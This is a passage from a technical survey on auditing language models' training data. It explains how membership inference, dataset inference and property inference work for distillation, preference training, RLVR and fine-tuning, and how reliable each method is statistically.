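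The auditor may also hold the questions without the answers. Developers who distil a reasoning model typically collect questions and have a teacher write out the reasoning, which stays private. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, first tried seven existing scores on the questions alone and got AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57. They then let the model answer each question, always choosing its most probable next token, and measured how certain it was of the first 300 tokens:

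$$S(q) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{300} (1 - p_i)^{0.6}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th generated token, and *E* is the number of those tokens with a probability below 1. A model that was trained on a question tends to assign higher probabilities to the first tokens of its answer, so a low score suggests that the model was trained on that question.

To keep style differences out of the experiment, the team split each question set at random, trained on 80% and tested on the rest. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.918 on the S1 dataset, 0.728 on LIMO and 0.649 on S1.1. On S1, the test caught 47% of the training questions at a 1% false positive rate. That is very good for single examples, but the result doesn't hold for all small datasets. In *WildTrace*, scores based on generated text stayed near chance after a much larger SFT run. The method also requires the probabilities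 of the generated tokens.

### Adding up the scores

An auditor who asks about a whole dataset can use scores that are too weak for any single example. Maini, Jia and colleagues, in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), set out the standard procedure:

1. Take the suspect examples and a held-out set from the same source, and split each at random into parts A and B.
2. Give every example several membership scores, such as its loss, its loss relative to how well a compression program shrinks it, the probability of its least likely tokens, and the change in loss when the auditor adds typing errors.
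3. On the two A parts, fit a linear model that weights these scores so as to separate the suspect examples from the held-out ones.
4. Apply the fitted weights to the two B parts, and use a *t*-test to check whether the average combined score differs in the direction that training would cause.

Splitting the data matters because a linear model can always fit some accidental differences between two sets. An auditor who fitted and tested the model on the same examples would mistake those differences for evidence.

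Suppose the two groups' average scores differ by *d* standard deviations, and there are *n* independent examples on each side. If the scores follow bell curves, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad z = d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}, \qquad p = 1 - \Phi(z)$$

Let the gap be 0.1 standard deviations. The AUC for a single example is about 0.53, which is practically useless. With 1,000 examples a side, *z* is 2.24 and *p* is about 0.013. With 5,000 a side, *z* is 5 and *p* is about 3 in 10 million. (These figures assume that the measured gap is exactly 0.1. In practice it would vary from sample to sample, and a test with 1,000 a side would get *p* below 0.05 about 72% of the time.)

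Maini and colleagues ran the procedure on Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, comes with a validation set that the developers split off at random. With 1,000 texts, *p* was below 0.1 for every part of the Pile. When the team compared two sets of validation texts, *p* was always above 0.5, so there were no false positives.

However, *z* does not distinguish a difference caused by training from one with another cause. Suppose the developer never used the customer-service dialogues, but their owner had published the tidier ones and kept the messy ones as a held-out set. If tidiness alone moves the scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the *p*-values are the same as if training had moved them by that amount: 0.013 with 1,000 dialogues a side and 3 in 10 million with 5,000. An auditor who accuses whenever *p* is below 0.05 would wrongly accuse this developer 72% of the time with 1,000 a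 side and almost always with 5,000. Collecting more data makes a false accusation more likely, even when the style difference is too small for most blind classifiers to detect. A difference of 0.02 standard deviations gives *p* = 0.16 with 5,000 a side and *p* = 0.0008 with 50,000.

Maini and colleagues deliberately produced such an error with one of the membership scores. They compared Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation set with Wikipedia pages written after 2023. The models had trained on neither, yet the score separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.7.

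Even with a random split, the test can fail if many examples come from the same document. In the blog experiment from *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, the researchers shuffled the posts before splitting them. With five passages from each unseen post, the standard test still gave a false positive (*p* = 0.002). With ten or more, *p* fell below 0.001. A classifier given only the text could barely tell the two groups apart, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.59.

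Part of the problem is probably that the *t*-test treats passages as independent, but passages from the same post share a topic. If 1,000 passages come from 40 posts, 25 from each, and scores within a post have a correlation of 0.1, the true variance of the average is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times what the test assumes, and the *p*-value of 0.013 should be about 0.11. An auditor can avoid this by averaging the scores within each post, or within each customer's dialogues, and testing those averages. This leaves far fewer data points but doesn't overstate the amount of independent evidence.

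### Doing without a held-out set or probabilities

The cleanest held-out set is a random sample that the owner kept private before publishing the rest, but few owners think to do this in time. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* proposes generated text as a substitute. Other researchers have worked on tests for when the model's output probabilities are unavailable. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, compare the suspect model's answers with those of models they trained themselves. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*, introduce CatShift, which involves fine-tuning the suspect model further and observing how its outputs change.

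| Method | Access to the suspect model | Test data | Correct detections | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic held-out text | Token probabilities for supplied text | One blogger's posts (fine-tuning) and 16 parts of the Pile (pretraining) | 17 of 17 datasets at *p* < 0.05 | 0 of 17 at *p* < 0.05; 4 of 17 at *p* < 0.1 |
| Locally trained reference models | Text only | Four public SFT datasets | 80 of 80 cases | 0 of 80 for models trained on unrelated data; 5 of 100 for models trained on the other half of the same dataset |
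| CatShift | Text and a fine-tuning service | 22 parts of the Pile (pretraining), Pythia-410M | 15 of 22 datasets at *p* < 0.1 | 0 of 22 at *p* < 0.1 |

To make synthetic held-out text, the auditor cuts the suspect documents into short passages and fine-tunes a generator on some of them. The auditor then gives the generator the beginning of each remaining passage, and it produces a new ending. The original endings become the suspect set and the new ones the held-out set. Paraphrasing the originals with GPT-4 was simpler but failed, because the paraphrases overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" and a classifier could tell them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. With the fine-tuned generator, the AUC fell to 0.52.

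The remaining difference still invalidates an ordinary *t*-test, so the auditor also trains two classifiers to distinguish original endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second is reliably better, the auditor attributes the improvement to training. In one experiment, omitting this step gave *p* below 0.001 for data the model had never been trained on. If the text-only classifier misses a difference in style that affects the suspect model's loss, the test will wrongly count that difference as evidence of membership. The table also shows a thin margin, since four datasets that were not used for training had *p*-values between 0.06 and 0.09. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* found that the good detection rate does not extend to small datasets.

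Zhou and colleagues observed that a fine-tuned model sometimes repeats its training answers almost word for word. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 instructions and answers, and then asked it the same questions. On 9,157 questions from four categories, it gave 1,490 near-copies of the dataset's answers, but it had already given 620 before the fine-tuning. Some questions have only one natural answer, like the riddle that says Alice's parents have three daughters, names two of them, and asks for the third. A count of near-copies therefore has to be compared with a baseline before it can be evidence of fine-tuning.

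The team takes five open models that never trained on the suspect dataset and fine-tunes a copy of each on it. It keeps only the questions for which fine-tuning moved all five models' answers much closer to the dataset's answers. If the suspect model's answers are clearly closer to the fine-tuned copies' answers than to the originals' on more than half of these questions, the team concludes that the developer used the dataset. When the team included all the questions, the method missed every model that had used the data.

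In the harder of their two experiments, which is closer to a real dispute, the team split each dataset in half, trained innocent models on one half, and tested them for the other. All five false accusations came from two of the four datasets, at rates of 2 in 20 and 3 in 20 for models downloaded from the web. The owner of the dialogues should expect such errors if the developer trained on a similar company's dialogues. The majority rule also gives no *p*-value, so an auditor has to estimate its error rate by trying it on innocent models. Even if the rule clears all 20 innocent models in a trial, its true false positive rate could be up to about 14%.

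CatShift relies on the idea that further training on familiar material changes a model's outputs more than training on new material does. The auditor records the model's completions for some suspect texts, fine-tunes it on about 600 others from the same dataset, and records the completions again. They repeat this for a dataset that the model has certainly not seen, and test whether the before-and-after similarities differ between the two datasets. CatShift therefore doesn't need the model's probabilities, but it still needs a held-out set, with the risks that brings.

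Xiong and colleagues report an AUC of 0.979 for Pythia-410M, and about 95% detection at a 5% false positive rate. Those figures depend on a threshold set with the right answers known. With a threshold of *p* < 0.1 fixed beforehand, they detected only 15 of the 22 datasets in the same experiment. They also tested GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for about $156 per dataset. Books thought to be in its training data gave *p* = 0.00006, and other books gave *p* = 0.71. These books came from BookMIA, whose members and non-members date from different periods, and that difference could explain the low *p*-value.

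All of CatShift's tests concerned pretraining data. Whether it works for SFT examples in a finished assistant is an open question.

### Getting the model to reproduce the data

If the model repeated a long, unpredictable dialogue from the dataset word for word, that would settle the question without most of this statistical analysis. Failing to extract one proves little, though. Hayes and colleagues examined the 713 actual training texts among the 1,000 that LiRA ranked most likely to be training data. They estimated that an auditor would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one.

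Barbero and colleagues had more success when they prompted OLMo 2 with the markers that open a user's turn. They compared 1,000 outputs from each of two prompts with the SFT data. The average similarity to the closest SFT example was 0.892 for outputs that followed the full set of markers and 0.857 for outputs that followed only the general start-of-text marker. From another open model, the team recovered a word-for-word copy of a polynomial-division question that the developers had used for reinforcement learning.

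To count matches, the team ran every output and every SFT example through an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. An output counted as a match if its similarity to the closest SFT example was at least 0.95, a cutoff the team chose by reading examples. The usual method compares characters and requires a similarity of 0.9. It matched almost none of 100,000 outputs, and the team estimates that it misses at least nine in ten of the examples that the model had in effect reproduced.

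The team needed the real training data for this because a model trained on thousands of arithmetic problems can also generate new ones in the same style, and an outsider who sees only the output can't tell a new problem from a memorized one. The owner of the dialogues is better placed because they can search their own 5,000 for matches. They would still need a baseline, since routine text nearly always has a close match in a large collection, as the average of 0.857 suggests. Running the same search on comparable dialogues they never released would show how many matches arise by chance.

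A surplus of matches would be good evidence that the model had learned from the dialogues, but weaker evidence that it did so during fine-tuning. Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was much more likely to reproduce an SFT example if its earlier training data contained similar ones.

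## Testing for preference pairs and reinforcement-learning problems

Most tests for fine-tuning data measure how well the model predicts a given answer, because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of fixed answers. Preference training instead changes how likely one answer is relative to another, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) supplies no answer to imitate. An auditor looking for data from these stages needs a different measurement and, usually, a copy of the model from before the stage began.

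### Scoring a preference pair

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, propose a test for preference data called PREMIA, which follows from the way DPO works. Preference training looks for a model that earns high rewards without drifting far from its reference model. For a reward *r*, the best such model is

$$\pi(y \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)\,e^{r(q,y)/\beta}$$

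where *Z*(*q*) is a constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. Let ρ(*y*) be the ratio π(*y* | *q*) / π_ref(*y* | *q*), which is how many times likelier an answer has become. Solving for the reward gives *r* = β log ρ(*y*) + β log *Z*(*q*). The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. DPO can therefore train on the pair without a separate reward model: its loss falls as log ρ(*y*⁺) − log ρ(*y*⁻) grows, which pushes ρ up for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. PREMIA's score is the difference between the two ratios:

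$$\Delta\rho = \rho(y^+) - \rho(y^-)$$

Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred SQL query from −60 to −59.3 and lowers that of the rejected one from −58 to −60. The preferred query is now *e*^0.7 = 2.01 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one *e*^−2 = 0.14 times as likely. The score Δρ is the difference between these ratios, about 1.88. If training had changed nothing, both ratios would be 1 and the score would be 0. But an unseen pair will usually score above 0 because the model also learns general preferences, so the auditor has to set the threshold using pairs that the developer certainly did not use.

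The score can understate how far DPO has separated a pair when both answers become less likely, which DPO allows. If the two log-probabilities fell to −61 and −64, the ratios would be 0.37 and 0.002, and Δρ would be only 0.37. But the log ratios would differ by 5, compared with 2.7 for the other pair, so an auditor who used log ratios would rank the two pairs in the opposite order.

Feng and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on two datasets. One contains Stack Exchange answers, with the higher-voted answer preferred, and the other contains film-review texts from IMDB, with the more positive text preferred. On Stack Exchange, PREMIA had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 for whole pairs across seven DPO models. Older membership scores, which are computed from one answer at a time, reached only 0.51 to 0.63 on the DPO models where the team tested them.

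Results were much worse on IMDB. The four small GPT-2 models had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.77, but the three larger models had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.56. The team attributes this to the task being too easy. Mistral-7B could tell preferred from rejected texts more than 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data. A model that has learned the rule "positive is better" also applies it to unseen pairs, which makes the pairs it trained on hard to distinguish from the rest.

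PREMIA needs token probabilities for both supplied answers, from the trained model and from a reference model. The reference doesn't have to be exact. When the team tested a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model using the 3-billion-parameter version as the reference, the AUC on Stack Exchange was still 0.88. But for a closed model, an outsider will rarely have either set of probabilities.

It is also unclear how well the test would work on a large assistant. Feng and colleagues' results are good evidence that DPO can leave a strong trace, but they trained small models on one dataset at a time, using 20,000 entries for IMDB. Shi and colleagues, whose better general-purpose tests scored exactly 0.50 on preference data, tested OLMo 2 models that the Allen Institute had trained on mixes of about 367,000 to 378,000 preference prompts.

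### Why a reward model hides the pairs

The same team also trained models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. On the same Stack Exchange pairs, PREMIA's AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.54. This makes the high DPO figures more believable, because if the trained-on pairs had merely differed in style from the others, we would expect some of that difference to show up in the PPO models too.

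With PPO, only the reward model trains on the preference pairs. Anything it memorises about a pair can affect the released model only if the released model generates similar text during training.

Weaker training does not explain why PPO leaked less than DPO. On Stack Exchange, the PPO version of Mistral-7B got a higher average reward (−0.77) than the DPO version (−1.04), and the model scored −1.95 before preference training. Feng and colleagues also argue theoretically that DPO overfits more, but their argument compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors and omits the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It makes their result plausible but does not show that DPO must always leak more.

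*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) supports the practical conclusion with a different measure, whether the model reproduces its training data. The risk that the final model would memorise examples from the reward model's training data was very low, but it could be much higher with IPO, which like DPO trains directly on the preference pairs. The study also found that examples memorised during earlier fine-tuning survived the reinforcement-learning stage, so if the final model reproduces an example, it may have learned it from a copy in the SFT data.

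How an auditor should read a failed test therefore depends on the training method. If the developer used DPO, a failed test on the right pairs is at least some evidence against their use. If the pairs went into a reward model, as some of Microsoft's Copilot logs did, a failed test on the released assistant is almost no evidence. Testing the reward model itself would be much better, if the auditor could get access to it.

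### Membership without an answer

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), which is about limiting what RLVR can reveal, treats a problem and its reference answer as one training record. The model's sampled attempts don't count as separate records, because the algorithm compares their rewards with one another before it updates the model. The auditor therefore tests whether a given prompt was in the training set.

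*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from October 2026, compares SFT and RLVR on the same problems. The researchers took 128 competition problems that the open model Qwen2-7B could solve sometimes but not always. They put 64 of them into a set of 640 training prompts and held back the rest. Then they measured how well the loss on the written reference solutions separated the two groups:

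| Training | AUC of the loss test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| SFT, one pass | 0.661 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.908 |
| RLVR, same exposure as one pass | 0.493 |
| RLVR, same exposure as two passes | 0.494 |

RLVR did raise the loss on the reference solutions, making them less likely, but the increase was 0.56 on the trained-on problems and almost the same on the held-back ones. The reward was based on the final result, plus a small bonus for formatting, so it did not favour the written solution to any particular problem.

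The model's behaviour did differ between the groups. Before training, it solved 14.1% of attempts on the problems it would be trained on and 13.2% on the held-back problems. After training, the rates were 17.0% and 8.8%. The 95% confidence interval for this gap of 8.2 percentage points runs from 0.8 to 15.9, so the true gap could be very small. More than half of the widening came from the model getting worse on the held-back problems.

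Likelihood tests of this kind have little to detect after RLVR, however good the auditor's access to token probabilities. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even after 60 training passes, rather than two, the loss on reference solutions gave AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.58.

### Comparing the model with its earlier self

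Liu and colleagues propose a test called DIBA, for "divergence-in-behavior auditing", which compares the released model with the checkpoint from just before RLVR. For each suspect problem, the auditor does the following:

1. Sample eight answers from each model, check all sixteen, and record each model's share of correct answers.
2. Go through the released model's answers token by token and measure how far its probabilities have moved from the older model's.
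3. Feed these measurements into a classifier that has learned from problems known to be in or out of the training set.

The main measure of movement in the second step is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(r_t - \log r_t - 1\right), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

where *o*ₜ is the *t*-th token of a sampled answer and *n* its length. A token with the same probability under both models adds nothing. One whose probability rose from 0.6 to 0.9 adds about 0.07 to the sum.

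The team deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by training them on part of a set of competition problems. DIBA's AUC was 0.71 and 0.75 for the models trained with GRPO, and 0.84 and 0.82 for those trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Likelihood scores adapted to the task reached at most 0.65. The team also reports that DIBA detected 7% to 15% of the training problems at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That false positive rate is uncertain because the evaluation covered only 508 problems. A rate of 0.1% here means no false alarms among a few hundred unseen problems, and the true rate could well be around 1%.

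DIBA works only on problems where RLVR changed the model's behavior. AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.55 on problems that the model always solved, both before and after training, and from 0.77 to 0.94 on those where its success was partial or had changed. This is mostly because GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group succeeds. The 7-billion-parameter models always solved about 190 of the 508 problems, and an auditor could learn almost nothing about those. For a related reason, DIBA's false alarms tend to be easy problems that the model never trained on but solved more reliably after training on similar ones.

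The test requires extensive access. Besides the earlier checkpoint and the token probabilities, the auditor needs a working checker and, for the results above, labelled problems from the disputed training run. Without such labels, the auditor can train their own model on public problems and fit the classifier to that model. Liu and colleagues found that this could still give an AUC above 0.7 when the data was well chosen, though they trained only one such model. A classifier fitted to one model size usually worked on the other, but performance dropped sharply when the training algorithm was different. Results were mixed when they withheld the token probabilities and estimated them with substitute models, and for GRPO the test then caught less than 1% of training problems at the strictest threshold.

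### Looking for answers that have converged

Other tests do not need an earlier checkpoint. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's range of solutions, more so for problems the model was trained on, and these tests rely on that difference.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, call their test Self-Critique. The auditor has the model solve the problem, always choosing its most probable next token, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. For each solution the auditor records the entropy at every token, a measure of how undecided the model was. Entropy is near 0 when one token has almost all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. With *E*₁ and *E*₂ as the two lists of entropies, the score is

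$$\cos(E_1, E_2) \times \frac{\min(|E_1|, |E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|, |E_2|)}$$

with zeros added to the shorter list so that the cosine can be computed. A high score means that the model followed much the same path although the prompt asked for another, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign of training on the problem.

The researchers evaluated Self-Critique on RL-MIA, a benchmark they made by planting problems in reinforcement-learning data. They added half of the problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two American mathematics competitions, to a collection of about 46,000. They also used two kinds of generated logic puzzle. Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.64 on a DeepSeek model of the same size, while the likelihood scores were close to chance.

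Some of the samples behind these averages are very small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the test compares 15 trained-on problems with 15 others, and an AUC of 0.72 from a sample that size has a standard error of about 0.09. The paper calls its setting black-box, but the auditor needs the probabilities of at least the few most likely tokens at each step. Using the top three worked nearly as well as using the top fifty.

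*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the model's text. The auditor samples 32 answers to a problem, including the reasoning, and computes the edit distance between every two of them, which is the number of character or token changes needed to turn one answer into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. For each answer, the auditor keeps the distance to its nearest neighbour, then averages the ten smallest of these 32 values. A low average means that at least some answers fall into tight clusters. Nearest neighbours suit this test because RLVR tends to leave a model with two to four standard solutions to a problem, and answers from different clusters can still look very different.

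The team has fairly good evidence that training causes this. They counted three-word fragments of mathematical reasoning that recurred in at least half of a problem's answers. After 50 training steps, they found 856 for problems used in training and 840 for others. After 200 steps, they found 4,673 and 3,476. Answers converged on both kinds of problem, so repetition alone isn't evidence that a model was trained on a problem, but the gap between the two counts grew from 2% to 34%.

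The method's average AUC was 0.70 over eight models. Four were 7-billion-parameter models that the team trained on the RL-MIA logic puzzles, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.80. The other four were released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and published training data, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The tests on released models are closer to a real audit, but they compared problems from each model's own training set with unseen problems from other collections, including hard olympiad problems. Harder problems probably lead to longer and more varied answers whether or not the model has seen them. Plain perplexity, which should detect little after RLVR, reached an AUC of 0.72 on two of the released models but only 0.44 to 0.59 on the four trained on the puzzles. Some of the apparent detection on released models may therefore come from a difference in difficulty.

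Rewording the training problems hardly changed the method's score (0.72 before, 0.71 after). That would help detect a developer who trained on a paraphrased benchmark, but a test that responded to the problems' difficulty, rather than their presence in the training data, would also give similar scores after rewording.

Self-Critique did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it. On logic puzzles, where Tao and colleagues had reported 0.63 to 0.67, it scored 0.43 to 0.54, and its average over the eight models was 0.51. The models came from new training runs, so this isn't an exact replication, but an auditor who gets one model and one attempt needs a test that still works after a new training run. Self-Critique reached 0.75 on the mathematics problems of another released model, which suggests that the signal exists but is unreliable.

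An auditor who finds convergence can suspect that the developer trained on the problems, but can't conclude that it did so with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tried their method on a model that had learned by imitating a reasoning model's worked solutions, and the method picked out the training prompts with an AUC of 0.76.

### Prompts used in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines features of RLVR and ordinary distillation. The student writes its own answer to a prompt, and training moves its token probabilities at each point in that answer towards the teacher's. There is again no fixed answer, so the auditor tests whether the prompt was used in training.

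Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Alignment*, use the teacher to work out which way the student should have moved. The auditor samples ten answers from the student as it was before distillation and computes, for the same stretches of text,

$$\text{gain} = \text{average of}\ \big[\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{before}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{after}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})\,\big]$$

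where *D*_KL measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. If the distance to the teacher falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the gain is 0.30. A prompt that the student never trained on may also show a gain, but it should be smaller. The full test, PAMA, adds four other measurements and a classifier fitted to labelled prompts.

For students with 1.8 to 4 billion parameters, PAMA had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.94 on competition mathematics. Adding the gain helped most, raising the AUC for the Qwen student from 0.77 to 0.88. Like the DIBA results, these come from planted contamination, with ten passes over just 1,000 prompts. When training on one prompt carried over strongly to others, the test performed near chance.

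An outside auditor would need token probabilities from the student before and after distillation, labelled prompts from the same run, and ideally the teacher. A related model can replace the teacher, with some loss of accuracy. *Leaky Students* (2026) describes another attack on the same kind of training, which uses new answers sampled from the student instead of the ones it wrote during training. This research began only in 2026, and for now it is more useful for checking an open model's documented training recipe than for testing a model available only through chat.

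### What more access buys

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads text, can settle what its outputs leave unclear. The method blanks out key information in a problem and in similar problems, and compares how strongly and in which direction the activations change. It also checks how stable the activations are when the wording varies. On three released models, the AUCs were 0.63, 0.80 and 0.54. Plain perplexity scored 0.68, 0.73 and 0.49 on the same problems, so access to the activations helped very little on average.

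Each of these figures comes from comparing 30 training problems with 30 from AIME 2026, so the standard errors are roughly 0.06 to 0.07, and the same concern about difficulty and date applies. Self-Critique had AUCs of 0.70, 0.44 and 0.42 in these comparisons. When Gwak and colleagues trained the first model for two more passes on data that included the same 30 problems, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.58 and then rose to 0.78.

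| Test | Access beyond text | Answers sampled per prompt | Models and data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMIA (preference pairs) | Token probabilities for supplied text; reference model | None | DPO models up to 7B, trained by the researchers | 0.90–0.93 on Stack Exchange; 0.50–0.77 on IMDB |
| DIBA (RLVR) | Token probabilities; earlier checkpoint; labelled prompts | 16 | 3B and 7B, planted contamination | 0.71–0.84 |
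| Self-Critique (RLVR) | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | 2 | 7B, planted contamination | 0.64 and 0.70 on average; 0.51 when others re-ran it |
| Convergence of answers (RLVR) | None, but the text must include the reasoning | 32 | Four 7B models with planted contamination; four released models | 0.57–0.80 planted; 0.66–0.76 released |
| PAMA (on-policy distillation) | Token probabilities before and after; teacher or stand-in; labelled prompts | 20 | Students of 1.8B–4B, planted contamination | 0.79–0.94 |
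| LaRA (RLVR) | Internal activations; known unseen problems | None | Three released models | 0.54–0.80 |

Convergence is the only one of these tests designed for text alone, but it uses the whole chain of reasoning, which the leading closed models don't fully show. The final answers may converge as well, but any model that can solve a mathematics problem would give much the same short answer every time. The signal was also stronger at higher sampling temperatures (settings that make the output more random), and an interface may not let the auditor choose the temperature.

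For an open model that shows its reasoning, the test is more useful when the auditor has a whole set of problems. Suppose a benchmark's owner published a random half of it and kept the rest private, and the model trained on the published half. If the test's AUC on single problems is 0.70 and its scores follow bell curves, the mean scores of the two halves would differ by about 0.74 standard deviations, and 50 problems from each half would give *p* ≈ 0.0001. With an AUC of 0.57, the lowest in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same 100 problems would give *p* ≈ 0.11. The random split removes the difference in difficulty that complicates the results on released models.

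## Estimating what a fine-tuning or preference dataset contained

Every test described so far starts from text that the auditor already has, such as a dialogue, a preference pair or a competition problem. Claims about a dataset's composition often come without any such text. For example, a supplier of medical software might say that half the patients in its fine-tuning data were women, without sharing any of the records. Researchers use the term "property inference" for estimating a percentage like this from the model.

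### Two ways to estimate a share

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on sets of 6,500 dialogues from ChatDoctor, a public collection of patients' questions and doctors' answers. Depending on the set, 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. The researchers tried two methods of recovering that share from the models' outputs.

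The simpler method is to sample and count. The auditor gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and samples 2,000 continuations. Another model labels the patient in each continuation as female or male, and the auditor drops the unclear cases and counts the rest. Huang and colleagues averaged the result over three openings.

The other method uses reference models fine-tuned on data with known shares of women. The team took more dialogues from the same source and built training sets with seven different shares, from 20% to 80%. They fine-tuned five or six models for each share, recorded how often certain words appeared in each model's outputs, and fitted a program that predicts the share from those frequencies. Both methods need only text from the suspect model, but this one also requires similar data and knowledge of the base model, the fine-tuning procedure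 and the size of the dataset.

Which method was most accurate depended on whether the training loss covered only the doctor's answer, as is usual in SFT, or the whole dialogue. The table gives the average error over the three shares, in percentage points. An auditor who always guessed 50% would be off by 13.3 percentage points on average.

| Base model | Answers only: sampling | Answers only: word frequencies | Whole dialogue: sampling | Whole dialogue: word frequencies |
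|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Counting works very well when the model was trained on whole dialogues, and 500 samples were enough to bring the error for Llama-3 below two points. When the model was trained only on answers, counting is worse than guessing. Patients usually reveal their gender in the question, and training on answers alone does little to change the questions a model generates, so these still reflect its earlier training. Before fine-tuning, Llama-1 produced female patients 64% of the time. Its errors after answers-only training imply estimates of about 66% when the true share was 30% and about 65% when it was 50%. The estimate looked accurate when the true share was 70% only because 70% was close to the rate before fine-tuning.

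Diagnoses were easier to count because doctors mention them too. For Llama-3 trained on answers only, sampling was off by 1.4 points for mental disorders (5.1% of the data) and 1.8 points for digestive disorders (12.7%). But it was off by 7.7 points for childbirth, giving an estimate of about 3% when the true share was 10.6%. Small errors on rare categories can also be misleading. Pythia's estimate for mental disorders was off by 1.8 points both before any fine-tuning on the dialogues and after answers-only training.

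Asking the model outright was no use. Llama-1's errors are what we would expect if it answered "about half" whatever the data contained.

### Calibrating the count

Suppose the auditor of the medical supplier labels 2,000 outputs and finds women in 34% of them. The standard error from sampling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{2000}} \approx 0.011$$

or about one percentage point, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 36%. The supplier claimed 50%, and it looks as though the claim is false. But the interval only describes how often the model volunteers a female patient. Training may have shifted that rate well away from the share in the data, and a larger sample would just measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

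Now suppose the auditor trains reference models on data with 30%, 50% and 70% women, and these models volunteer women in 26%, 34% and 42% of outputs. With *s* for the share in the data and *g* for the share in the outputs, the three points lie on the line

$$g = 0.14 + 0.4\,s$$

An output share of 34% therefore points to a data share of 50%, and the supplier's claim survives.

The calibration also widens the error. Models trained on the same share won't all volunteer women equally often. If τ is the standard deviation among them and *b* is the slope of the line, then the standard error of the estimated share is about

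$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{\frac{g(1-g)}{n} + \tau^2}$$

With *b* = 0.4 and τ = 0, this is 2.6 points. If τ is three points, it rises to 8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 66%. Sampling more outputs from the supplier's model can't remove τ, and the auditor needs several reference models at each share to measure it. If the line is nearly flat, as the count was for Llama-1 after answers-only training, calibration can't help much because the count contains almost no information about the share.

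The reference models also have to be built with a pipeline similar to the developer's. If the auditor had started from a different base model, the three reference shares might have been 36%, 44% and 52%. The same 34% would then point to a data share of 25%, and an honest supplier would seem to have doubled its figure. Huang and colleagues tested such a mismatch by using Llama-3 reference models to audit Llama-1. For answers-only training, the error rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20, whether the true share was 30% or 70%. Always estimating 50% would also give 20-point errors, so the method was probably no longer distinguishing the models. For whole-dialogue training, the mismatch had little effect.

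The auditor's data must also match the developer's. For Llama-3 trained on answers, the most informative words included "cigarette" and "squats", which both became rarer as the share of women rose. These words help only if smoking and exercise are linked to gender in the same way in both datasets. Huang and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both datasets from one source and changing only the share of women. They left diagnoses out of the reference-model test because it is hard to find matched data for several properties at once.

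A cooperative developer could remove some of this guesswork. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) describes ways for a developer to prove to a customer or regulator what share of its training data has a given property, but these methods assume that both sides know the distribution the data came from.

### Why pretraining is easier to read than chat training

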